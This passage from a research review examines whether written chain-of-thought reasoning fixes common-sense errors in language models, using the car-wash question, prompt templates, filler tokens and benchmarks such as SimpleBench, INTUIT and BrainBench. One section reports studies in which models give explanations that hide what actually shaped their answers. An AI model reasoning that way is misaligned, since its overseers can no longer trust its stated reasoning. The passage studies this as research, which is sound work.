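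The researchers suspect that ChatGPT had met enough similar puzzles in training to pick up the same habits. Size is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI derived ChatGPT-3.5 from the GPT-3 model in the table. Another possible cause is the training in which developers adjust a model towards the replies that people rate highly. If the model has just learned a recipe for each type of puzzle, its success is weak evidence of understanding. The semantic illusions make this less likely, because no single recipe solves them. GPT-4 also got 88 per cent of those right without writing out its reasoning.

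Haste alone therefore doesn't explain why a model that answers immediately gets the lily pad question right but the car wash question wrong. The comparison with human haste is also limited, since *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most wrong answers in a similar set of tests were not the ones people tend to give. Human-like errors were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up only 21.7 per cent of responses.

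### Ordinary common-sense questions

Most common-sense tests don't use trick questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without chain of thought, from 110 papers, to find out where it helps. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic problems (those a program could solve by following rules), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logical reasoning. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent.

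They also ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions, with these average scores:

| Kind of question | Immediate answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Longer reasoning in everyday language | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Even on knowledge questions, the gain from reasoning before answering came largely from mathematics. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95 per cent of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

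To see why chain of thought helps, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short computer program. The model then answered straight away, worked through the plan in writing, or gave it to software to execute. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through it in writing helped more, and the software usually did best. Chain of thought seems to help mainly by letting a model carry out calculations and keep track of the results, as the theory of transformers would suggest.

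Common-sense questions often require no calculation. One example asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and being careful is little help to someone who doesn't think of one. The car-wash question is similar, because the difficulty is thinking of the car at all.

An average gain of less than one point is weak evidence that common-sense errors generally come from haste. But the results varied by model. Claude 3 Haiku gained 2.9 points on the common-sense questions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 3.5. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that people wrote to require several steps. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, for example, it helps to compare their densities. The models also had less room to improve on common sense than in mathematics, because they already got three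 quarters of the common-sense questions right.

### When reasoning makes the answer worse

People sometimes do worse at a task when they put their thoughts into words. For instance, describing a face may make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six such tasks from psychology and found that chain-of-thought reasoning hurt performance on three of them.

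The first task was to learn an artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them. GPT-4o got 87.5 per cent right when it answered immediately and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned first. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 94 per cent answering immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did about equally well with or without reasoning. The second task was to match pictures of faces, and reasoning lowered the scores of all six models, although one drop was too small to be significant.

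The third task comes closest to the car wash. The model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own colour, and the earlier vehicles and their correct labels stayed in the prompt, so the model could get all ten right by looking up the colours. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get everything right when it answered immediately, and 12.5 when it reasoned first.

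Liu and colleagues think the reasoning led GPT-4o to rely on the rule that worked for most vehicles rather than on the labels it had already seen. "Walk if it's close" is also a rule that usually works, and a model that reasons about distance may rely on it even more.

Reasoning did not cause the same consistent harm on the other three tasks. When models had to spot contradictions between pairs of sentences, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent on one set but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2 to 68.2. It had no significant effect on a task about tilting glasses of water. Several models got better at choosing the best of four flats from long descriptions, a task on which people can do worse because they forget details. Liu, Geng and colleagues described these tasks in 2024 as showing no negative effects, but they call the effects mixed in the conference version of the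 paper (2025). Whether thinking harms people's performance on a task is therefore only a rough guide to whether reasoning will harm a model's.

Later studies also find that more reasoning can make answers worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe and intend. Longer reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting it helped. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a justification, but did so less when made to reason before looking at the options.

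*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker really wants when the model reconsidered an overly literal reading. On some questions about everyday physics, however, the model started with the right idea and abandoned it after more reasoning. The car wash question involves both intent and physics, because the model has to recognize that the user wants the car washed and that the car therefore has to get there.

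*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, how likely the model was to end up with the right answer. With thinking switched on, the share of responses that were on course from the first step to the last rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Almost all of this increase came from responses that would otherwise never have been on course. Few responses started badly and recovered halfway. This does not fit the idea that a model first settles on a wrong answer and then corrects it while reasoning. The written steps may still have been needed, because a model can be almost certain to reach an answer and still have to write out the steps to get there.

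The same researchers gave a small model 100 everyday moral questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer in the prompt. With the hint, most of the model's reasoning steps had no real effect on its final answer. If a short distance works like a hint, a model could write several careful paragraphs and still recommend walking.

### The car-wash question with a template

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested several prompts on the car-wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews, had answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of InterviewMate's instructions caused the difference.

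The most successful part was STAR, an interview-preparation template that has the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo compared it with a sentence casting the model as an expert adviser, and with facts about the user, a woman called Sarah who was at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20 times in each condition. If an answer was wrong or unclear, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

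| Added to the question | Right at first | Right after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Adviser role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts about Sarah | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and template | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 | (none needed) |

The facts about Sarah included the car's location, but the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. The template added no facts but worked far better, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Missing information was therefore not the main problem. The differences between the last three rows are only one or two answers each, too few to show that the extra facts helped when added to the template.

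Jo attributes the template's success to the line in which the model describes the task. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task as something that had to happen to the car, such as getting it to the car wash, which made driving the natural recommendation. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there.

The adviser role raised the typical response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, because the model wrote more, but it produced no correct answers. Responses with the template took about as long, at 7.9 seconds. A longer reply was therefore not enough, though some of the adviser's extra text may have come after the recommendation, too late to affect it. Jo did not test "Let's think step by step", which would have shown whether a general instruction to reason works as well as naming the task.

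In about a tenth of the failures, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One reply read, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive". A failure to recall the fact can't easily explain this. The model seems instead to have failed to connect the fact with the journey, which a supporter of the missing-understanding account would expect.

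After the follow-up question, the model corrected nearly every wrong answer it had given without the template. This is consistent with both the forced-answer and unused-knowledge accounts, but as Jo concedes, the question is leading. Jo also suggests that a wrong answer is harder to correct when the model has built a structured argument for it, but this is only a possibility, since there were just four such answers.

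In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried the template on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a prompt of about ten lines, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a second run. But when the same template was inside InterviewMate's full instructions of more than sixty lines, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

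Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which supposedly made the model state its conclusion before it used the template. The main evidence is a single reply from a separate manual test. In that reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. The explanation is plausible, given that Wei and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning after the answer.

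The main trials give less support to the idea that the model answers too soon and then reasons properly, as it did in the manual test. In the 20 trials with the first profile, Jo's scoring found no reply that mentioned the need to get the car there. If the idea were right, at least some replies should have mentioned the car. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little space for four steps. Jo did not test these instructions separately, so any of them might be responsible.

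With the second profile, six replies recommended driving and seven mentioned the need to get the car there, but only two did both. Some of the correct recommendations may therefore not have been based on that need.

The perfect score with the short prompt needs some caution too. Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without the template, so the newer model might have done well anyway. Extended thinking was also switched off, so the result doesn't show how Sonnet 4.6 performs as a reasoning model. Each study used one model and one question, and a template that suits this errand may not help with questions about umbrellas or banknotes.

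Jo also measured accuracy only on an errand that requires taking the car. The replies in all 100 successful trials mentioned this requirement, so the model was probably not just favouring driving. But Jo never tried the gift-card version, so we don't know whether the template leads the model to recommend driving only when the car is needed.

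## Whether the gain comes from extra computation or from the words

Jo's adviser prompt made Claude write more about the car wash, but Claude still recommended walking every time. A model that writes a hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers runs a hundred more forward passes and also has a hundred more tokens of text as input. Either could be what helps. If it is the extra passes, a row of dots should work about as well as reasoning, but if it is the words, the dots should do nothing.

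### Dots, pauses and repeated questions

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried the dots on a large chat model. On eight multiple-choice tests, they replaced the model's reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for each question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any test. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they lowered it slightly, while real reasoning raised it from 59 to 63 per cent. TruthfulQA is probably the closest of the eight to the car-wash question, since it also has tempting wrong answers. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit seems to have come from its meaning rather than its exact phrasing.

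The model may never have learned to use the dots. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, therefore trained a small model from scratch with a special "pause" token scattered through its training text. They then trained it on each task with 10 or 50 pauses after the question, and ignored its output until the last pause. Its score rose by eight points on CommonsenseQA but by only one on school maths problems. Chain of thought, by contrast, brings large gains in maths and small ones in common sense.

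The pauses had to be present when the model answered. A model that saw them in its early training but answered without them scored 27.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, barely above the ordinary model's 26.9. Adding pauses only in the later training on each task gave weaker results and lowered the maths score. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary training teaches a model to be "quick". But their best model got only about a third of the common-sense questions right, so the result may not carry over to large models.

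In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer that could use meaningless dots to decide whether any three numbers in a list cancel out, meaning each column of digits adds up to a multiple of ten. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. The network can use each dot to add one pair of numbers, and a later layer can then check for a third number that cancels the sum.

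All these additions can happen at once. But dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps, so they don't give it the extra power that written steps do.

Even this limited use was hard to learn. The network succeeded after training on a mixture of dots and written solutions whose steps did not depend on one another. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than a network that answered immediately. It also didn't learn to use the dots from written solutions whose steps built on earlier ones, as most human reasoning does.

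Recent large models can use filler without any such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer maths problems immediately after either a count from 1 to 300 or several copies of the problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, dots and mock Latin worked about as well as counting. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to show a measurable gain. GPT-4 showed none on arithmetic, scoring 10.5 per cent with nothing added, 10.3 with filler and 10.8 with ten copies of the problem. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3.

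| Study and task | Added before the answer | Immediate answer | With the addition | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues: algebra problems | Dots | 28% | No gain | 43% |
| Goyal and colleagues: CommonsenseQA | 10 pauses | 26.9% | 34.8% | Not tested |
| Goyal and colleagues: school maths | 10 pauses | 7.5% | 8.5% | Not tested |
| Pfau and colleagues: three numbers that cancel | Dots | 66% | 100% | 100% |
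| Pfau and colleagues: pairs that cancel, in disguised lists | Dots and repeated input | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Greenblatt: easy competition maths, Opus 4.5 | Counting to 300 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% |
| Greenblatt: easy competition maths, Opus 4.5 | Five copies of the problem | 45.2% | 51.2% | 90.6% |

GPT-4's defenders were therefore right that it needed room only if they meant room to write down intermediate results. Opus 4.5 does benefit from extra passes, but only about an eighth as much as from written reasoning. Greenblatt adds that the benefit of extra passes may be limited to arithmetic, which the car-wash question doesn't involve.

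### Reasoning that defends an answer

The words can help only if the answer depends on them. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what led the model to its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that it could be unfaithful in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, they arranged the solved examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. Both changes biased the models towards wrong answers, lowering accuracy across 13 tasks by as much as 36 per cent. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

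One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. With ordinary examples, Claude wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence is plausible. When the answers in the examples were all (A), which here meant "implausible", it wrote that "eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American football or golf. Claude had the relevant knowledge about soccer but gave a different explanation to fit the other answer.

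Reasoning models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent. These figures depend partly on the scoring, since different methods of classifying the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

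A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning might still rely on the rest of that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested this more directly by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an answer. They found that the same model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Having the full reasoning rather than none changed its answer less than 10 per cent of the time on easy school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

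### When a model settles on its answer

Several studies from 2026 test whether a model's answer can be predicted from its internal activity before it appears in the text. They use probes, which are simple programs trained to make that prediction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) probed five small chat models just before they began to reason. Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.98 on questions about whether a historical statement contains an anachronism and whether a social act is acceptable. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning usually helped most.

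The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models reasoned. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed with it. In one case, a model invented the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, much like the replies to Jo that acknowledged the car had to be there and still recommended walking. (In a reasoning model, the same intervention rarely changed the answer.)

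However, reasoning can still change an answer that a model reached without it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Difficulty matters in large reasoning models too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly test recall, probes could often predict the final answer near the start, long before another model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted sharply, so at least some of the visible hesitation reflected a real change inside the model.

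Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at questions where reasoning helped. The model usually went from uncertainty to its final answer within a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. When they changed a fifth of the numbers in one model's working on hard maths problems, it kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs if the changes came before it had settled on an answer, and in 95 per cent if they came afterwards. The early text influenced the answer, but much of the later text, including apparent double-checking, did not.

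Mistakes don't always come from settling early either. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of a model that reads both pictures and text. The model had settled on its wrong answer by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8 per cent of them, and settled later in the rest.

### Long arguments for walking

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) applied similar methods to the car-wash question using Qwen3-8B, a small open model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Of 210 replies, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 did neither. Depending on the prompt, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of the sampled replies, with or without reasoning. The STAR template, which had worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed every time.

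Most of the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared when the limit on each reply rose from 1,024 tokens to 4,096. Under Jo's original limit, many replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Reasoning still accounted for nine of the ten correct replies.

To test whether the model favoured an answer before giving it, Jo used a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's internal activity. Its reading just before the recommendation was "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 clear readings on unrelated text. The reading was also "walk" in five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. This suggests that walking was the default and that reasoning occasionally overcame it. But the sample is small, and the readings depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. They also didn't show that the preference for walking grew stronger as the reply went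 on.

If a model settles on an answer from a first impression and then justifies it, writing more text only makes the justification longer. *The Carwash Test* (chorrocks, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5.2 in its "Think Deeper" mode. The car wash in the question was 100 feet away. Copilot first searched the user's work files for anything about a car wash and found nothing. It then explained at length why walking wins "most of the time", with bold headings, a list of reasons, a rule of thumb and a safety checklist. It ended by asking what type of car wash it was.

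We can't tell from a reply like this whether Copilot had chosen walking before it began to write. It may have been undecided but considered only the distance at every step. In another of these tests, ChatGPT 5.3 began with "Drive" and ended by recommending walking, so it clearly wasn't defending its first word. Whether or not the answer was chosen in advance, a longer discussion of the distance would not have helped.

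chorrocks concludes that extended reasoning helped DeepSeek and harmed Mistral. The results don't support this. DeepSeek recommended driving in both modes, and the published totals imply that Mistral's fast mode failed just as its thinking mode did. Llama 4 also recommended walking in both modes, and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended driving in both. There was only one run of each, but in these four comparisons, switching on reasoning never changed the recommendation.

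### One process run many times

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote Antikythera's chapter on generality, thinks slow reasoning is the fast process run repeatedly. He therefore considers it a mistake to assume, as the argument so far does, that either the first impression or the reasoning must control the answer. He draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who were puzzled by how reason could have evolved if it was so different from animal instinct. They suggested that the same kind of mental mechanism could produce both, as a single network does in a language model.

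This weakens any version of the forced-answer account in which extra time brings in a more careful faculty. The model produces each sentence of its reasoning from quick impressions, and a prominent detail such as the distance can influence every sentence.

But it also explains why reasoning can work. A process that gives a bad first answer to "Should I walk or drive?" may give a good one to "What has to be at the car wash?" If the model writes down the second answer, it can use that answer to reconsider the first. This depends on the model generating the useful question, which extra passes alone don't ensure.

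The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, compares language models to inner speech, which in people is one part of a larger mind. A child learning to tie a shoelace may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, and the words direct the child's attention and keep the steps in order. But the child also has eyes, hands and a memory of the last attempt. Buckner argues that a language model on its own lacks such faculties, including an imagination for trying out unfamiliar situations. This description fits early models like GPT-3 better than later ones.

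Like the rhyme, Jo's template directs the model's attention to the task. On Agüera y Arcas's view, that could be enough, because the same network can supply the next step once the text directs it correctly. On Buckner's view, a person told to think about the task can picture the car still in the driveway, while a language model on its own can only produce more words about it. The two views differ on whether better-directed reasoning could give a model common sense, but neither gives a reason to expect it from longer reasoning alone.

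## What models trained to reason still get wrong

Reasoning models are the most direct test of the forced-answer account because they don't have to answer at once. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released in September 2024, got fewer than half the questions right on a test of everyday reasoning that ordinary people found fairly easy. If haste had caused the common-sense errors, most of them should have disappeared with that model. Models have since caught up with people on that test, though reasoning seems to account for only part of the gain.

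### The climb on SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording, according to a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent.

| Model | When it held this score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
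| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The June figures appear in Doroshenko (2026), in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, and the September figures appear in *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit. SimpleBench's own home page also lists Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent.

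Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points over the nine people is too small to show that it is better than people in general. Each person answered 25 questions, so the human average is based on 225 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way. A safer conclusion is that the best models are now level with people on these questions.

That counts against the view that language models could never pass such a test. It doesn't refute the missing-understanding account, since newer models may have acquired some of the understanding that older ones lacked. Contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, may also have helped. Tabbit notes that the project offers a question set for download.

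The rise doesn't give the forced-answer account much support either. All the models in the table can reason before they answer, so the score doubled among models that already had this ability. Developers may have taught the later models to reason better, but they also changed the models' size and training data, and the leaderboard doesn't separate these causes.

### How much of the gain came from reasoning

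Some older entries on the leaderboard come in pairs, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9% | The same model with thinking switched on | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.9% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | DeepSeek R1 | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 26.3% | Kimi K2 Thinking | 39.6% |

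The ordinary models also reasoned before answering, since the standard prompt, as Epoch AI explains, tells them to think step by step and write out their reasoning. The pairs therefore compare a chain of thought requested by the prompt with one shaped by training.

Three of the reasoning versions gained 12 or 13 points, which is decent evidence that better reflection corrects some common-sense errors. But each is a separately trained model, and its developers may have changed more than the reasoning. Turning on thinking mode in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with nothing else changed, raised its score by 1.5 points, or about three questions.

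Models without any reasoning mode also made gains as large as the biggest of these. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.5 per cent and the October version 41.4, almost the same as o1-preview. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, scored 34.5 per cent, nearly twice GPT-4o's 17.8.

OpenAI's SimpleBench scores fell over three successive models. GPT-5 scored 56.7 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 53.2, both at their high reasoning setting, and Aigazine, a news site, reported 45.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. A different reasoning setting could explain some of that last drop, but successive reasoning models shouldn't get steadily worse if reasoning is what the questions require. The SimpleBench team suspected that an earlier model, GPT-4o, had scored disappointingly because OpenAI optimised it for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.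 The same trade-off might explain GPT-5.2's score, though nobody has shown that it does.

Small reasoning models also did badly. On the leaderboard, o1-mini scored 18.1 per cent, level with GPT-4o, and o3-mini scored 22.8. These models were good at mathematics for their size, so they could evidently follow a long argument. They may have lacked the everyday knowledge that a larger model picks up.

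### A small reasoning model against 147 people

*INTUIT* allows a closer look at one of these small models. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues wrote templates for very short stories and had a program fill in the details. In one story, someone either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the reader has to predict what happens next. The rest of the story and the four possible answers stay the same. Both versions require the same reading, so if a model answers correctly only when the ornament is put down gently, it is failing to work out the consequence of the fall.

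The program produced 5,760 questions from 24 templates. The researchers gave them to o3-mini and to three models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini). They also recruited 147 people, who each answered some of the questions. They excluded anyone whose median response time was under 20 seconds, so the human scores don't come from snap judgements.

On the control version of stories that required a single inference, people scored about 86 per cent, by the researchers' statistical estimate. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, scored 2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse, scoring 11 points below people. Relative to people's scores, all four models' scores fell by 10 to 25 points when a story depended on what an object is for, and by 10 to 28 points when it depended on what somebody intends. They rose when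 a story depended on somebody's feelings.

Other stories changed two things, such as whether the ornament falls and how much it is worth, so that the reader might have to predict both the damage and the owner's reaction. Adding up the researchers' estimates gives these approximate scores:

| What the story required | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither inference | 70% | 82% | 71% |
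| The main inference only | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| The added inference only | 64% | 61% | 37% |
| Both | 52% | 55% | 45% |

The forced-answer account does not easily explain the third column. o3-mini beat people on the main inference but fell far behind them on the added one, even though it had equal room to reason about each. It seems to have followed the main event of the story and missed the other detail, as a model does when it takes into account the distance to the car wash but not the need to bring the car.

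o3-mini might also have lacked some of the facts. The researchers tested the models separately on background knowledge, such as which objects in a story were fragile, and o3-mini got 77 per cent of these questions right. This is weak evidence for the missing-understanding account, because GPT-4o scored only 59 per cent and still came closest to people on the single-inference stories. The knowledge questions also offered "There is not enough information to know" as an option, so a model that answers cautiously may have got some wrong despite having the relevant knowledge.

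Prunty and colleagues think that their multiple-choice format makes language models look better than they are and that people would do better with pictures or video. The comparison is also limited because o3-mini is a small model and GPT-4o is a large one. Reasoning didn't make up for the difference in size, but the experiment can't show what reasoning would have added to GPT-4o.

### The same model with thinking on and off

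*BrainBench* tests two models in both modes, so that size doesn't affect the comparison. Its 100 questions fall into 20 categories, each built around a particular trap, and the results count three answers to each question, or 300 per model. One question is whether to google the solution or phone the provider when an internet connection is down. Another is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired.

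Turning on thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3 to 80.3 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 70.7 to 74.0, gains of about 3 points. GPT-4o scored 39.7, which is 31 points below GPT-5.4 when neither used thinking. The 3-point gains may understate what reflection contributes, because the models could write out some reasoning in their ordinary replies, though it would take a very large understatement to account for the gap between 3 points and 31.

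Size can't fully explain these results either. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored 74.3 per cent without thinking, matching GPT-5.4's score with thinking. Anthropic's training method or training data must matter a good deal.

The models did worst on hidden constraints like the boat's and on questions about what someone could see from a given position, averaging 40 per cent on both. They did best, at 95 per cent, on questions about doubling and other rapid growth, probably because they had seen so many lily-pad puzzles in training. Even GPT-4o-mini got 80 per cent of those right but every hidden-constraint question wrong, a difference that a lack of time to think doesn't explain on its own.

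The effect of thinking on hidden constraints is unclear. GPT-5.4 improved by 13.3 points and Opus 4.6 got worse by 6.7. Each category has only five questions, which makes 15 answers per model, so GPT-5.4 got two more right and Opus 4.6 got one fewer. The most striking loss, GPT-5.4's fall of 26.7 points on everyday physics, calls for the same caution because it is a difference of four answers.

The distribution of Opus 4.6's errors when it was thinking is a more reliable clue. It answered 74 questions correctly every time, but on the other 26 it was right in only 19 of 78 attempts. The model tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly, whereas occasional slips would be spread more thinly over more questions.

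Some of those questions may be flawed. None of the eight models ever gave the expected answer to three of them, and *BrainBench* has no human scores to show whether people would. The questions are supposed to be trivial for people, but someone who writes a trick question can't easily judge how obvious the answer is.

Most models did slightly worse on Chinese translations of the questions, but Opus 4.6 without thinking scored 6 points higher, twice as much as it gained from thinking on the English questions. *BrainBench* suggests that Chinese phrasing may disrupt habits that the model learned from English text. If so, the result supports the unused-knowledge account, because translation adds no facts and no extra room to reason, but it is only one result from one model.

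### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A cleaner way to test whether a model understands a problem is to change details that shouldn't matter. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) does this with a problem in which models are told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. The tempting mistake is to repeat the number of sisters given in the question.

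| Version | Alice's siblings | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

The researchers tested each model on each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. This gap changed little whether the prompt allowed only the answer or told the model to think carefully and check its work. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average of 65 per cent, while many models never got an answer right.

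GPT-4's wrong totals for Newman's sum were scattered, but on version 3 most models usually gave the same wrong answer, four. Taking a vote among many replies would therefore have repeated the mistake.

The models also passed three control tests, which asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls are in the family. The third question has the same answer as the original one, yet a model could count five girls in the family and still say their brother has four sisters. Adding "Alice is female" raised scores, although the original question already calls Alice "she".

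These results look like a failure to use knowledge, since the models could do every part of the problem and a redundant reminder helped. But a supporter of the missing-understanding account could argue that someone who pictured the family would see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, whatever the numbers were, and would not need to be told she is female. On this view, the controls show only that the models could do each part separately, and understanding a family means being able to put the parts together.

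Nezhurina and colleagues take the second view. They describe the swings as a failure to generalise and argue that the four versions are equally difficult, which may not be quite true. In the version with the extra reminder, GPT-4o did well when Alice had one or two sisters and badly when she had four or six. Perhaps a short list of sisters makes it easier to notice who is missing. However, the swings persisted when the researchers added 60 to every number, and a model is unlikely to list that many sisters.

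Researchers tested reasoning models on two harder versions of the problem. One asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. In their worked example, Alice has one brother and one sister. Her mother's sister has no children but has six nephews and nieces. Three of them are Alice and her siblings, so the other three are cousins. Her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces. Three of those five are again Alice and her siblings, so the other two and his sons are four more cousins, which makes seven in all.

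On this problem, o1-preview was right nearly every time, whatever numbers it contained, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus stayed below 20 per cent. The forced-answer account predicts this kind of result, because the problem has many steps, each depending on the result of an earlier one. But o1-mini, also a reasoning model, scored close to zero.

o1-preview was less steady on a problem about two overlapping circles of colleagues. Only one number differed between the six versions, yet it was right more than 80 per cent of the time on one version and less than 60 per cent on another. A revised version of the study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that reasoning models are clearly better than ordinary ones but still show strong swings. It names DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini among them.

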